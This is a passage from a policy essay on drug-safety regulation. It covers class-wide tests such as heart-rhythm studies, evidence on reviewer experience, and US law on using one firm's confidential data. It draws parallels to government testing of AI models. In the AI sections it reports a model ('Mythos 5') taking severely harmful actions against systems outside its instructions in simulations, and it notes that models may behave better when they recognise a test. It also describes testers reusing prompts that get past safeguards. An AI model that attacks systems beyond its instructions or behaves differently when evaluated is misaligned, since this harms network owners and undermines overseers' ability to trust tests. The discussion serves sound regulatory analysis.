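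In 2005, regulators in the United States, Europe and Japan agreed on a guideline called ICH E14, under which companies test most new drugs for this effect. A typical study gives the drug to several dozen healthy volunteers. To pass, the company must show with 95% confidence that the drug lengthens the interval by less than 10 milliseconds. Some volunteers also take an antibiotic with a known small effect, because a study that can't detect that effect could also miss a similar one from the new drug.

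These studies have typically cost a few million dollars, a small fraction of the cost of a diabetes heart trial. They can be small because they measure a surrogate that changes in almost everyone who takes a risky drug, rather than fatal events that occur in one person in many thousands. But some drugs lengthen the interval without causing dangerous rhythms, so the test can discourage companies from developing safe drugs. Since 2015, companies have often been able to avoid a separate study by analysing heart recordings from their early trials.

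### When a broad requirement is worth it

Suppose a fraction f of the products in a class has a hidden harm, a test detects it with probability s, and early detection prevents damage worth H. Testing every product is worthwhile if f × s × H exceeds the cost of one test, including the cost of any delay. This calculation leaves out false alarms and unexpected benefits. A known shared mechanism raises f, and a good surrogate lowers the cost. Heart-rhythm testing has both advantages. The diabetes trials were expensive, and f for the harm they targeted turned out to be low, but they proved worthwhile partly because of results that the calculation doesn't count.

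Regulators need to weigh class-wide warnings separately, because a warning on a safe product can keep people from a treatment that helps them. The asthma case suggests that it makes sense to warn about the whole class early, then use trials to show which products don't need the warning. But the boxed warning stayed on the combination inhalers for over a decade, mostly because the FDA didn't order the trials until 2011.

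### No equivalent yet for AI

By mid-October 2026, no regulator was publicly known to have responded to incidents at some leading AI developers by requiring all of them to run a particular test or add a particular safeguard. The closest step was a set of questions from the EU.

On 29 August 2026 the EU AI Office sent its first formal information requests to developers of general-purpose models. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of requests. One covered the safety and security of models, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The other dealt with copyright and went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

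Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) instead links the group of more than 30 companies to safety and security. The Commission hasn't published a list of recipients, so it isn't clear how many developers had to answer the safety questions. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies received binding requests. The article connects the requests to the cyberattacks by AI models earlier in the year.

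The requests resemble the FDA's 2003 letters to antidepressant makers, but the FDA told every company to run the same search and return the counts. The EU appears to have asked for documents and explanations of each company's own practices, which are harder to combine. Developers can face fines for incorrect or misleading answers. As of 11 October, the Commission was still reviewing the replies and had not announced any violations or penalties.

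The Commission could come close to a class-wide test by using its evaluation powers to run one test on every developer's most capable model, but it has not announced plans to. The AI Act requires developers to test the riskiest models and report serious incidents, but these duties predate the incidents of 2026 and don't prescribe a common test. The American cyber benchmark is a common test, but developers can decline to take part.

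The drug cases suggest starting with a cheap test for a specific fault. A regulator could put every new model in a simulated network, give it a task it can't complete by permitted means, and count how often it attacks systems outside its instructions. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of Anthropic's simulated runs, so the regulator could include it as a check on the test, as heart-rhythm studies include the antibiotic. If Mythos 5 passed, the test would be too weak to clear other models.

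If a new model made no such attacks in 300 independent runs, the regulator could be 95% confident that its attack rate in that setting was below 1%. The runs would cost about $130,000 even at $429 each, the typical cost of a successful GPT-6 Astra attack in UK AISI's hardest published range. At that price, testing models that turn out to be safe wastes little money. The greater danger is that the tests falsely reassure the regulator, because a model may recognise the simulation and behave better than it would on a real network.

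The case for a class-wide safeguard is weaker. If regulators made every developer block requests about hacking, the rule would also stop security staff from using the models to find and fix weaknesses. As with the epilepsy warning, the rule would burden users of the safer models even though no one had shown that those models needed the restriction.

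## Whether reviewers' experience across applications improves safety decisions

A class-wide rule depends on FDA staff judging correctly which drugs are alike. The argument that this judgment improves as files accumulate depends on the agency holding the files, reviewers of new drugs remembering or finding the relevant ones, and their decisions improving as a result. In the antidepressant case, nobody combined the FDA's reports until GSK's warning, and the agency then took months to act on Mosholder's count.

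### How much a reviewer sees

Some reviewers have decades of experience to draw on. In the talk *Accumulated wisdom from 3 decades of pre- and postmarket safety review*, Racoosin (2025), who had recently retired, describes a career that began at the FDA in 1995. It included nine years in the division for neuropharmacological drugs, during which she worked on the antidepressant analysis.

*The FDA Revolving Door* (Yang, 2023) traced the careers of 724 reviewers who worked on 1,121 drug applications approved between 2009 and 2019, by matching names in FDA review documents with LinkedIn profiles.

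| Approved applications worked on | Reviewers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 145 | 20% |
| 2–5 | 265 | 37% |
| 6–10 | 131 | 18% |
| 11–20 | 87 | 12% |
| 21–50 | 70 | 10% |
| More than 50 | 26 | 4% |

More than half of the reviewers had worked on five or fewer approved applications. These counts leave out applications that the FDA never approved, which are confidential, so the reviewers' real experience was somewhat broader. Still, only a few dozen reviewers had seen enough applications to notice patterns across many firms' drugs.

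By May 2021, about 52% of the 724 were still at the FDA. Another 20% had joined drug companies that had submitted applications, and 28% had gone elsewhere. (People with LinkedIn profiles may change jobs more often than other reviewers, so the true losses could be smaller.)

Even after half of the FDA's reviewers leave, most old applications can still have at least one of their original reviewers at the agency. If an application had six reviewers and each had a 52% chance of still being there, the chance that at least one remained would be about 99%, assuming they left independently. But each reviewer handles a particular part of the application, so if only the statistician noticed a problem, the FDA has only about a 50% chance of still being able to ask that person about it.

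### The closest thing to a direct test

Few studies have directly tested whether experience leads to safer decisions. Yang mainly studied reviewers who leave for industry, but also included each reviewer's years at the FDA in the analysis. Yang measured safety by the number of side-effect reports a drug received after approval.

Each additional year of a reviewer's experience was associated with about 0.4% more reports, but this result is compatible with no effect. The 95% interval for ten additional years runs from about 2% fewer reports to 10% more.

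That may not rule out a large benefit, because every reviewer on a team is assigned the same count of reports. If reports depend on the team's average experience, and colleagues' levels of experience are unrelated, the estimate for one member of a six-person team captures only a sixth of the effect. Ten more years of average experience could then still reduce reports by about a tenth. Years at the agency are also a poor measure of how many similar drugs someone has reviewed. And the data include only approved drugs, so they miss any benefit from reviewers using past experience to stop a dangerous one.

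Reviewers with senior titles did slightly better, with about 9% fewer reports. This could reflect what they had learned, or the ability that got them promoted.

When a company doubled the total FDA experience of the former reviewers it employed, the drugs it then submitted had about 11% fewer reports after approval. Yang compared each company with itself over time, so permanent differences between companies can't explain this, but a company may hire former reviewers while improving its safety work in other ways. If the effect is real, reviewing drugs teaches people something useful about safety. The FDA may not get the full benefit, because drugs reviewed by people who later joined industry had about 10% more reports than other drugs from the same company, though this difference was only borderline significant. Yang's explanation is that some reviewers are lenient toward possible future employers.

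### Evidence from factory inspectors

In *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, Macher, Mayo and Nickerson studied 14,162 FDA inspections of drug factories by 783 inspectors between 1990 and 2003. An inspector who had done ten inspections in the previous 12 months was 20 percentage points more likely to report violations requiring official action than one who had done five.

Experience from inspections one to two years earlier had no significant effect in the main analysis, and a negative effect when the researchers allowed for differences between factories. The researchers suggest that inspectors forget. The effect of training varied by course. A course on sterilisation raised the chance of a serious finding by about 26 percentage points, while one on making active ingredients lowered it by about 33.

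The FDA tries to vary which inspector visits which factory, so comparisons between inspectors are fairer than comparisons between drug reviewers. But the busiest inspectors may still be sent to the most suspicious factories, and finding more violations doesn't necessarily protect more patients.

*Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) examined recalls of medical devices, an outcome closer to patient harm. Compared with an inspector's first visit to a factory, the risk of a later recall was 21% higher after the same inspector's second visit and 57% higher after the third. The data covered 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls, and inspection results strongly predicted recalls only when the inspector was new to the factory (INFORMS, *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations*, 2017).

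The researchers attribute this to managers relaxing once they know the inspector. They estimate that rotating inspectors would prevent about 100 recalls a year and cost $800,000 in extra travel. The 57% figure is uncertain because the appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* lists only 171 third visits. Inspectors may also return to factories they already have reason to worry about.

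Jin and Lee (2014) found a similar pattern in restaurant inspections. In *A Tale of Repetition*, they report that Florida inspectors who were new to a restaurant recorded 12.7% to 17.5% more violations than inspectors on their second visit. Part of the difference arose because new inspectors looked with fresh eyes.

So experience across many firms may improve a regulator's judgment, while repeated contact with one firm may worsen it. This favours pooling, but an agency that gives each company a regular reviewer could give its reviewers more repeated contact with one firm than experience across firms. None of these studies covers the review of new drugs, where a reviewer who has followed a drug for years may know things about it that a newcomer would miss.

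### Approvals just before a deadline

Reviewers have less time in the last weeks before a deadline, but no less experience. If rushed decisions are worse, knowledge of earlier drugs helps only when reviewers have time to use it.

Since the 1990s, the FDA has collected fees from drug companies and in return aimed to make its decisions by target dates. In 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared drugs approved just before these dates with drugs approved in the months after them. Carpenter told the Harvard News Office (2008) that companies were two to three times as likely to withdraw the rushed drugs from the market over safety concerns. The rushed drugs were also two to seven times as likely to get an additional boxed warning. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found that approvals clustered before the deadlines and that drugs approved then had more safety problems.

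One possible explanation is that difficult applications take all the time available. But applications that miss the deadline should be even more difficult, and drugs approved late had fewer problems. However, the delay may have given the company time to supply better evidence.

In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) avoided some of this difficulty by looking at dates unrelated to any particular drug. Approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges had significantly more reported harms, including hospitalisations and deaths. According to a Cato Institute brief (2021), the researchers also checked whether the drugs had differed beforehand, for example in the diseases they treated, though such a check can't catch differences that nobody recorded.

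Another analysis found no deadline effect. It covered more than 200 drugs submitted from late 1997 and launched before 2010, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug regulation. Companies withdrew 11 of the drugs for safety reasons, and 30 got new boxed warnings. How close a drug's approval came to the target date predicted neither outcome. The analysis concluded that reviewers might not be able to foresee such problems at all.

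But 11 withdrawals are too few to show whether approval near the deadline raises a drug's risk of withdrawal. If a quarter of the drugs were approved near the deadline, and this made them two and a half times as likely to be withdrawn, a test based on 11 withdrawals would find a statistically significant difference less than one time in five.

Downing and colleagues studied 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) reports that 32% of them later had a withdrawal, a new boxed warning or an FDA safety announcement. The rate was higher for drugs approved near a deadline. KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals Followed By Major Safety* reports that the rate was lower for drugs approved in under 200 days, perhaps because some applications contain clearer evidence of safety.

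Companies withdrew three of the 222 drugs, including Bextra, which was withdrawn over heart risks. Bextra was the same type of painkiller as Vioxx and Celebrex, and the FDA already had the files on both when it approved Bextra. A single case is weak evidence, especially since the Vioxx file contained little about heart risk, but here the agency held files on related drugs and still did not prevent a harm they shared.

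Most of this evidence suggests that rushing makes decisions worse, though the size of the effect is uncertain. It doesn't show whether experienced reviewers cope with deadlines better than new ones, which would be more relevant to pooling.

### Why direct tests are so hard

The cleanest test would randomly assign applications to teams with more or less experience of similar drugs. Suppose 32% of drugs reviewed by the less experienced teams later had a safety problem, and experience reduced this to 24%. The test would need about 490 drugs in each group, by the same formula that gave the size of a drug trial. The FDA would take 44 years to approve enough drugs for both groups at the rate in Downing's study, and researchers would then have to wait for safety problems to appear.

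If applications are not randomly assigned, experienced reviewers may get the hardest ones, which would make them look worse than they are. The second drug of a type may also be safer than the first because its maker learned from the first drug's side effects, even if the FDA learned nothing. Or it may only seem safer because reviewers, having learned from the earlier file, put the known risk on its label from the start.

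The hardest problem is that researchers can count only the harms that someone discovers. Suppose 10 of every 100 approved drugs have a serious hidden harm and regulators discover 40% of these harms, so they record four. If reviewers' decisions improve so that only seven in 100 approved drugs have such a harm, but regulators now discover 80% of them, they record between five and six, which is more than before despite the better decisions.

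This makes historical comparisons hard to interpret. Drugs approved after the 1992 law that introduced company fees had 26.7 new boxed warnings or withdrawals per 100 drugs, compared with 21.2 for those approved before it, according to *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014). The FDA's archive had grown in the meantime, but faster reviews, riskier drugs or better detection could each explain the rise, so the comparison doesn't show that the extra files made decisions worse.

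*How safe are new drugs?* found that the share of new drugs eventually withdrawn in Canada didn't change between 1990 and 2009, and was 4.2% overall. But from 1998 to 2011, reports of side effects rose ninefold while prescriptions only doubled. If regulators were getting better at finding harms, a constant rate of withdrawals could mean, among other things, that there were fewer harms to find or that the threshold for withdrawing a drug had risen. The article raises the possibility that reviews had become less strict, and notes that settling the question would require internal government documents.

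Researchers could instead compare the FDA's review divisions, since some see many more similar drugs than others. A report from the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, compared 12 divisions using nearly 200 products launched between 2004 and 2012. The cancer and antiviral divisions approved drugs about twice as fast as the average, with no loss of safety, according to the report. But GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found that most divisions' average review times were within two weeks of each other after accounting for the applications' features. Much of the apparent difference in speed may therefore come from the kinds of drugs each division handles. Even if a division is faster because of experience, it may have learned only to process paperwork efficiently, rather than to spot problems early.

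### Losing experienced staff

The FDA was already short of experienced inspectors before the 2025 cuts. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) found that the agency carried out 36% fewer inspections in 2023 than in 2019, partly because it lacked investigators. The FDA had also paused many inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic. If Macher and colleagues are right that experience fades within about a year, the pause could have made even the inspectors who stayed less effective.

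In April 2025, the FDA cut about 3,500 positions, affecting more than one in six employees. *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity* reports that senior decision-makers in drug safety lost their jobs, and that the division that answers questions about drugs lost 75% to 90% of its staff. The article predicts, but does not measure, slower reviews and later detection of harms. The effect on newly approved drugs will be slow to appear; Downing's team followed its drugs for a median of 11.7 years.

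The cuts could even make the safety record look better for a while. The division that lost most of its staff also handled side-effect reports from doctors and the public. If fewer people read those reports, the FDA may issue fewer warnings about drugs that are just as dangerous as before.

Software can make up for some lost experience by finding old files that no current employee remembers. It works best when a reviewer knows what to look for. For example, someone who had worked on the antidepressant trials would know to check for vague labels like the one in Study 329. A fair test would give the software to some review teams and not others, then count the relevant earlier cases each team found. This would take months rather than decades, but it wouldn't measure whether the teams' final decisions were safer.

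### Experience at the AI institutes

The typical reviewer in Yang's sample had worked at the FDA for six years, while nobody at UK AISI can have worked there for more than about three. The American center is about as young, and its changes of director have made continuity harder. Some testers have experience from AI companies, but they usually know only one developer's models well.

On the other hand, an AI tester can see many products quickly. UK AISI tested 30 or more systems in about its first two years. Someone who worked on all of them would have seen more products than most FDA reviewers in Yang's sample did in 11 years. It is less clear how much of that experience stays useful, given how fast models change.

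Better testing also doesn't lead directly to safer decisions, since those are up to the developer.

The value of experience for testing itself would be much easier to measure than at the FDA, because several people can test the same model. An institute could give half its testers the notes from earlier developers' models, then time how long each tester takes to get past a new model's safeguards. If the logarithm of that time has a standard deviation of 1, meaning that times commonly differ from the typical one by a factor of nearly three, the number of testers needed in each group to detect a halving is about

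2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln 2)² ≈ 33.

Few institutes could spare 66 testers for one model. But an institute could have a smaller group test several models, changing which testers get the notes each time.

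## Legal limits on using one firm's confidential data to judge another firm's product

A reviewer who remembers a relevant old file still has to know whether she may use it. Companies own much of what they submit, and American law treats four uses of it differently:

- disclosing one firm's data to a rival or to the public
- relying on one firm's data to approve a rival's product
- using one firm's data to question or refuse a rival's product
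- publishing a result that combines several firms' data

Looking for shared risks mostly involves the last two, which face the fewest legal obstacles.

### Disclosing a firm's data

The drug statute's main secrecy rule is section 331(j) of the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*. It bars anyone from exploiting what the FDA has learned about a "method or process" that qualifies as a trade secret, or revealing it outside the health department. FDA staff may still discuss the information with each other and show it to courts hearing cases under the statute, and they can't use the rule to withhold it from Congress.

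The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for any federal employee to disclose confidential business information without legal authority. Anyone can request government records under the Freedom of Information Act, but agencies may withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

The Justice Department's *FOIA Guide 2004 Edition* reports that a federal appeals court adopted a narrow definition of "trade secret" in a case against the FDA. The FDA's own definition requires a direct link to how a company makes its product, so the process for coating a tablet would qualify, but the number of patients who developed liver damage usually wouldn't. The FDA can often withhold that number anyway, as confidential commercial information. Since a 2019 Supreme Court decision, agencies no longer have to show that releasing such information would cause substantial competitive harm.

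Section 331(j) protects the owner of the secret, and a Justice Department opinion concludes that the owner can waive the protection fully or partly. An FDA official who wants to tell one company about another's results can therefore ask the owner for permission.

### Relying on it to approve a rival

For drugs approved after 1962, the FDA used to treat the first company's safety and effectiveness data as confidential property. A company that wanted to sell a copy had to repeat many of the original tests. In 1984 Congress let makers of generic human drugs instead show that their copies deliver the same amount of the active ingredient to the blood. In return, the original makers got longer patents and a period of data exclusivity, during which the FDA may not rely on their data to approve a competitor's product.

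A new active ingredient generally gets five years of exclusivity, and a change that needed new clinical trials gets three. Biologics, which are made from living cells or organisms, get 12. A competitor that runs all its own trials usually doesn't have to wait for data exclusivity to end, though a patent may still block it.

Section 505(b)(2) of the drug statute covers products that resemble an approved drug but aren't exact copies. The applicant can rely on the FDA's finding that the approved drug is safe and effective, and has to study only the differences. According to Pink Sheet's *Pfizer, Pharmacia Protest Inclusion Of Drug Innovator Data In "Paper NDAs"*, the two companies objected and asked the FDA to bar applicants from relying on unpublished studies by the original drug's developer.

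In an October 2003 letter answering four petitions about section 505(b)(2), the FDA reaffirmed that applicants may rely on its findings even when those findings are based on another company's confidential data (FDA, 2003; Ropes & Gray, *FDA Confirms Alternative Pathway for Drug Approval*, 2003).

The distinction between a finding and the data behind it has practical consequences for reviewers, though it can look artificial because the FDA couldn't have made the finding without the data. That same month, the FDA approved AmVaz, a blood pressure drug from the Indian company Dr. Reddy's that contained a different salt of the active ingredient in Pfizer's Norvasc. In February 2004 the agency suspended the approval. It had discovered that a reviewer had referred to some of Pfizer's studies in his written review, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA AmVaz review could take two months* (2004).

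BioPharma-Reporter's *AmVaz decision could block biogenerics* (2004) attributes the suspension to Pfizer's claim that the application itself illegally used its safety data. Either way, the problem was the use of Pfizer's data, not the reliance on the FDA's earlier finding. (Later that month, a federal appeals court blocked the drug for a different reason, Pfizer's patent.)

Exclusivity doesn't stop the FDA from using an innovator's data to warn about a rival's drug. In 2004, for example, the FDA used several companies' data to add a risk warning to antidepressant labels, not to approve a drug.

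### The six-year rule for devices

Congress has twice relaxed the rules for medical devices that need full FDA approval. Under a 1976 law, the agency could not use one company's application to show that another company's device was safe or effective. A 1990 law let the agency use the data starting one year after it had approved four devices of the same kind. The FDA never used that provision, according to its *Guidance on Section 216 of the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act* (2000).

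Since 1997, section 520(h)(4) has let the FDA use data from a device application six years after approving it, except for manufacturing methods, product composition and other trade secrets. The FDA may use the data to approve another device, move a type of device into a different risk class, or set a performance standard or special safety requirement for that type. Competitors may benefit, but they gain no right to see the data.

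The FDA first used the rule in a proposal to ease regulation of lithotripters, machines that break up kidney stones with shock waves. The rule let the agency use data from five applications it had approved in 1991. The agency believed it already had enough evidence for the change, so the pooled data only added support. It expected the rule to be most useful for decisions like this one, which apply to a whole type of device.

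Except under the six-year rule, the U.S. Code's *General provisions respecting control of devices intended for human use* bar the FDA from using confidential data as the basis for moving a device out of the strictest class. This mainly prevents the FDA from using one company's data to help its competitors. The Code of Federal Regulations also requires the FDA to publish a detailed summary of safety and effectiveness data when it approves or rejects a device in that class, so competitors have some information during the six years.

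### When the government has to pay for using data

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property without just compensation. The leading case on whether this covers test data is the Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). The chemical company Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data about its pesticides, which it gave to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Monsanto sued because the pesticide law let the agency use the data to evaluate competitors' applications and disclose much of it to the public.

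The Court held that trade secrets can be property. It then asked whether Monsanto had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" when it submitted the data, meaning good reason to believe that the EPA wouldn't use them this way. The answer depended on the law at the time.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Is use for a rival's application a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about use within the EPA | No |
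| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Confidentiality and exclusive use of trade secrets | It can be |
| From 1 October 1978 | Ten years of exclusive use of data on new active ingredients | No, if the EPA follows the law |

For the middle period, there could be a taking only if the data were trade secrets under state law and Monsanto had designated them as such. There was no taking if the competitor's payment, which an arbitrator could set, made up for the loss. Even if there was a taking, the Court allowed Monsanto to claim only money and did not let it stop the EPA from using the data.

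Justice O'Connor dissented in part. She thought publicly disclosing the pre-1972 data would be a taking, but that the EPA's internal use of the data needed a separate inquiry into what Monsanto had expected.

Under the test, a government can keep data available for pooling simply by telling companies in advance how it will use the data. But an agency can lose this freedom by promising too much, as the FDA did with a drug for newborn chicks.

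Tri-Bio Laboratories wanted to sell Gentaject, an exact copy of a Schering drug that protects day-old chicks from bacterial infections. Schering's patent had expired, so Tri-Bio referred the FDA to Schering's data. The 1984 law on generics didn't cover animal drugs, and the FDA refused. A federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, upheld the refusal in *Tri-bio Laboratories, Inc. v. United States of America* (1987).

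A 1971 FDA regulation required applicants to get written permission before using another company's information. The court held that this regulation gave Schering a reasonable expectation that its data would not be used without permission, and therefore a property right, even though Congress had made no such promise. The court found no sign that Congress wanted taxpayers to pay Schering for the use of its data, so the FDA couldn't use it.

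During the lawsuit, the FDA tested Gentaject itself and concluded that the drug was safe and effective. The agency still couldn't approve it, because the statute did not allow approval based on the agency's own tests. The judges acknowledged that the result might seem "curious" and left the problem to Congress, which created a generic route for animal drugs in 1988.

### Using it to question or refuse a rival

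Neither case prevents the FDA from using one company's data against another company's product. The Third Circuit explained in a footnote that the Trade Secrets Act and section 331(j) restrict disclosure, not use inside the agency.

When Tri-Bio asked the Supreme Court to take its case, the U.S. government's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (1988) argued that the animal drug statute let the FDA consider information from outside an application, but only as a reason to refuse the application. The brief quoted the trial court's view that the FDA doesn't have to make the applicant's case, but "need not ignore any information within its knowledge" that casts doubt on a drug.

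The law on human drugs is similar but leaves more room for argument. The FDA can refuse an application for inadequate safety tests, and it can also consider other information it has "with respect to such drug". Lawyers might dispute whether that phrase covers a trial of a different company's compound. After approval, evidence from related drugs can justify an order for a new study. The withdrawal rules in Congress' *P.L. 75–717* (1938), as amended, also allow the FDA to act on clinical evidence that was not in the original application.

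American law therefore lets the FDA act on bad news from another company's file more easily than on good news. If firm A's confidential trial suggests that a type of drug is dangerous, the FDA can ask firm B for more tests, but it generally can't use A's trial to excuse B from tests that the trial suggests are unnecessary. This difference suits a search for shared harms, but it also means that pooling pushes reviewers towards caution.

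### What may a reviewer say about a failed trial?

Suppose firm A tested a compound in 200 patients, saw four cases of serious liver injury, and abandoned the drug without publishing anything. Firm B now wants to run a large trial of a compound with nearly the same structure, which it has given to 50 people without any liver problems. Even if B's compound carried the same 2% risk, there would be a 36% chance of seeing no cases in 50 people, so B may sincerely believe its drug is safe.

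An FDA reviewer who worked on both files may reread A's results and discuss them with colleagues. She may then ask B:

- for every patient's liver enzyme results, including small increases
- to test patients' blood more often and stop treatment if the enzymes reach a set level
- to check in the laboratory whether the body turns the compound into something toxic
- to explain why the chemical structure shouldn't be a concern

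If B's answers aren't good enough, the FDA can put the trial on hold on the grounds that the trial would expose participants to an unreasonable risk. When B later applies for approval, the FDA can refuse if B hasn't adequately tested for liver damage.

The reviewer may tell B that its compound's structure raises a concern about the liver and that B's data don't resolve that concern. Without A's permission, she may not tell B the name of A's compound, the number of injuries or the details of the trial. She normally can't confirm that A's trial took place, because FDA regulations keep the existence of an unapproved experimental drug confidential unless the company has made it public.

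A reviewer's questions can reveal confidential information. If she asks company B to look for a particular breakdown product, and only one other company has worked on similar compounds, B's chemists may guess why. She can reduce this risk by asking every company with a similar compound the same question, or by recommending the test in public guidance. She could also ask company A to release its safety results. A might agree if it has left the field, but probably not if it is developing a successor.

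A refusal is safest if it rests on gaps in B's own evidence, because B can challenge a refusal at a hearing and can't respond properly to a trial it isn't allowed to see. In this example, B's own data would probably be enough to decide the application anyway. If B treated 300 more patients without a case, the upper 95% limit on the risk would be about 1%, half the rate in A's trial.

B's data would help much less with a rare harm. If the true risk were 1 in 2,000, a trial of 300 patients would have about an 86% chance of seeing no cases, and other companies' files might contain the only warning. In that situation, the FDA would have the strongest scientific reason to use those files but also the most difficulty explaining its decision to B.

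### Publishing a combined result

The FDA has published pooled results from confidential data. Stone and colleagues described their 2009 analysis of adult antidepressant trials as an "analysis of proprietary data" in its title. They reported estimates for individual drugs as well as the average.

This publication carried little legal risk. An odds ratio doesn't reveal how a company makes its drug, so section 331(j) should not apply. The companies had also sent the datasets in response to a request for a safety analysis across their products, so they could hardly claim they expected the FDA to keep the datasets separate.

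Combining data doesn't always conceal each company's share. Suppose the FDA reports a total of 30 injuries among two companies' patients. A company that had 10 of them knows that its competitor had 20. With nine companies, it learns only the total for the other eight. Frontier AI has few developers, so this would be a bigger problem for a testing institute than for the FDA. UK AISI left company names out of its main trend results, but that wouldn't always prevent such subtraction.

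### Walls between companies' files in the FDA's AI tools

Until recently, FDA staff often had to search several clumsy computer systems to find information the agency held. In 2026 the agency began connecting Elsa, its AI assistant for staff, to HALO, a platform that combines more than 40 data sources.

In *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*, written for the law firm Skadden, Turow (2026) warns that this could weaken the separation between companies' data. A company might benefit from a competitor's trade secrets or regulatory strategy without either company knowing. Staff could also accidentally combine different companies' files, now that the old systems no longer keep them apart.

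Turow writes that the FDA is not allowed to look at one company's application to inform its review of another's. She doesn't cite a law for this, and her claim is broader than the government's position in the Tri-Bio case. It reasonably describes the limits on using a competitor's data to support an approval, but not the FDA's power to follow up evidence of harm.

FDA officials say that Elsa doesn't train on companies' submissions and that its connection to the databases leaves a record of where information came from. Keeping submissions out of training makes the model less likely to repeat firm A's secrets when a reviewer asks about firm B, but it doesn't address a reviewer who searches both firms' files. The record is more useful for that. The FDA could trace the AmVaz problem because the reviewer had written down which studies he used. When a reviewer doesn't write this down, a search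 log could help, provided someone checks it.

If the FDA blocked all searches across companies, it would lose much of the benefit of having the files in one place. Officials say that before these tools, staff spent about half their time gathering information for reviews. A better rule would let staff search any company's file for signs of harm, but require them to record each search and keep confidential results out of the evidence for approving a competitor. Reviewers should be wary of a search that finds nothing. One FDA official warned that the tools can give different answers to the same question and don't assess the quality of the evidence.

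### The case for and against secrecy

Developing a product costs far more than copying one. The Supreme Court reported that the average pesticide company tested 20,000 chemicals for each one it brought to market, and that development could take 14 to 22 years. If competitors could use the data for free, fewer companies would pay to produce it. The Third Circuit accepted that secrecy might make generic drugs somewhat more expensive, but thought consumers would gain in the long run from the new products it encouraged.

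Data from failed products can also be commercially valuable. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, when Public Citizen sued the FDA for unpublished records, Schering joined the FDA's side and argued that releasing its tests of an antifungal drug would alert competitors to its work on a successor. Public Citizen replied that disclosure might save competitors from developing a dangerous drug, but would also protect future trial participants.

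*Access to Pharmaceutical Data at the FDA*, published by Public Citizen, contrasts this secrecy with science, where researchers build on each other's published results. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check the regulator. In the mid-1970s, federal investigators found fraud at Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, the largest private pesticide testing laboratory in the United States. In 1982, a union federation and an environmental group complained that about 200 pesticides approved on the basis of the laboratory's studies were still in use and that the public couldn't see those studies.

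The arguments for secrecy are strongest for manufacturing methods and for good results that a competitor could use to get a cheap approval, and weaker for a trial that shows a compound is dangerous. If firm B gave its compound to 1,000 people and the risk matched that in firm A's trial, about 20 would suffer serious liver injuries. If the trial result were disclosed, A would lose some of its head start on a successor and the advantage of watching B waste its money. A good compromise would be to release the evidence of harm but let A keep its chemistry and future plans secret for a limited time.

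The commercial arguments give little reason to stop the FDA from using A's results internally. B might save some money by learning early that its compound is dangerous, but it wouldn't get A's data or a cheaper approval.

### Confidentiality in American AI testing

American law has no equivalent of data exclusivity for AI developers, because there is no approval process in which an agency could rely on a competitor's data. The Trade Secrets Act covers federal employees who test models, but it restricts disclosure, not internal use. These statutes therefore do not prevent a government tester who finds a problem in one firm's model from looking for the same problem in another's.

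Contracts could take that freedom away. Executive Order 14409 makes access to the most capable models subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, intellectual property, nondisclosure and use, according to the Federal Register. A restriction on use could be stricter than drug law. If an agreement let officials use test results only to judge the developer's own model, they couldn't cite a weakness in that model as a reason to test a competitor's.

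The order also directs agencies to share their assessments of models' cyber abilities with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so its drafters evidently expected some findings to leave the government. How much agencies share may depend on the details of the voluntary framework. Because the order creates no rights that developers could enforce against the government, they have a reason to insist on a signed agreement.

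The full texts of the institutes' testing agreements do not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether they contain any of these terms, each of which could restrict pooling more than the drug statutes do:

- A limit on purpose, so that testers can use the results only to evaluate the model they came from. The FDA used paroxetine's results as a reason to question the makers of eight other drugs.
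- A duty to delete or return records. Mosholder could start his count because the FDA still had the companies' old reports.
- A right for the developer to approve what others see. No antidepressant maker could veto the FDA's pooled analysis.

The FDA's rules are the same for every sponsor, but an institute negotiates an agreement with each developer. To publish a comparison of five models, it has to comply with five agreements. One strict agreement could force it to leave out a developer or make the whole comparison less detailed.

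Because testing is voluntary, a developer that fears leaks can stop cooperating, which strengthens the case for secrecy. An institute may therefore have to accept strict limits on disclosing a developer's results. It should be more reluctant to accept limits on using them, because a developer loses very little when testers use its results to decide what to test in a competitor's model.

Developers also have a weaker claim to own the results than Monsanto had, because Monsanto paid for its tests, while the institutes pay for the tests they run. A sensible agreement would protect the developer's model and documents but let the institute keep its test results and methods.

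Suppose a tester writes a prompt that gets past developer A's safeguards. Unless the agreement forbids it, she could try the same prompt on developer B's model and tell B if it works, without mentioning A. If she wrote the prompt with the help of A's confidential description of its filters, giving it to B might reveal how those filters work and help someone attack A's product before A has fixed the problem. She might then have to find another way to show B's weakness, or wait.

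### British, European and state rules

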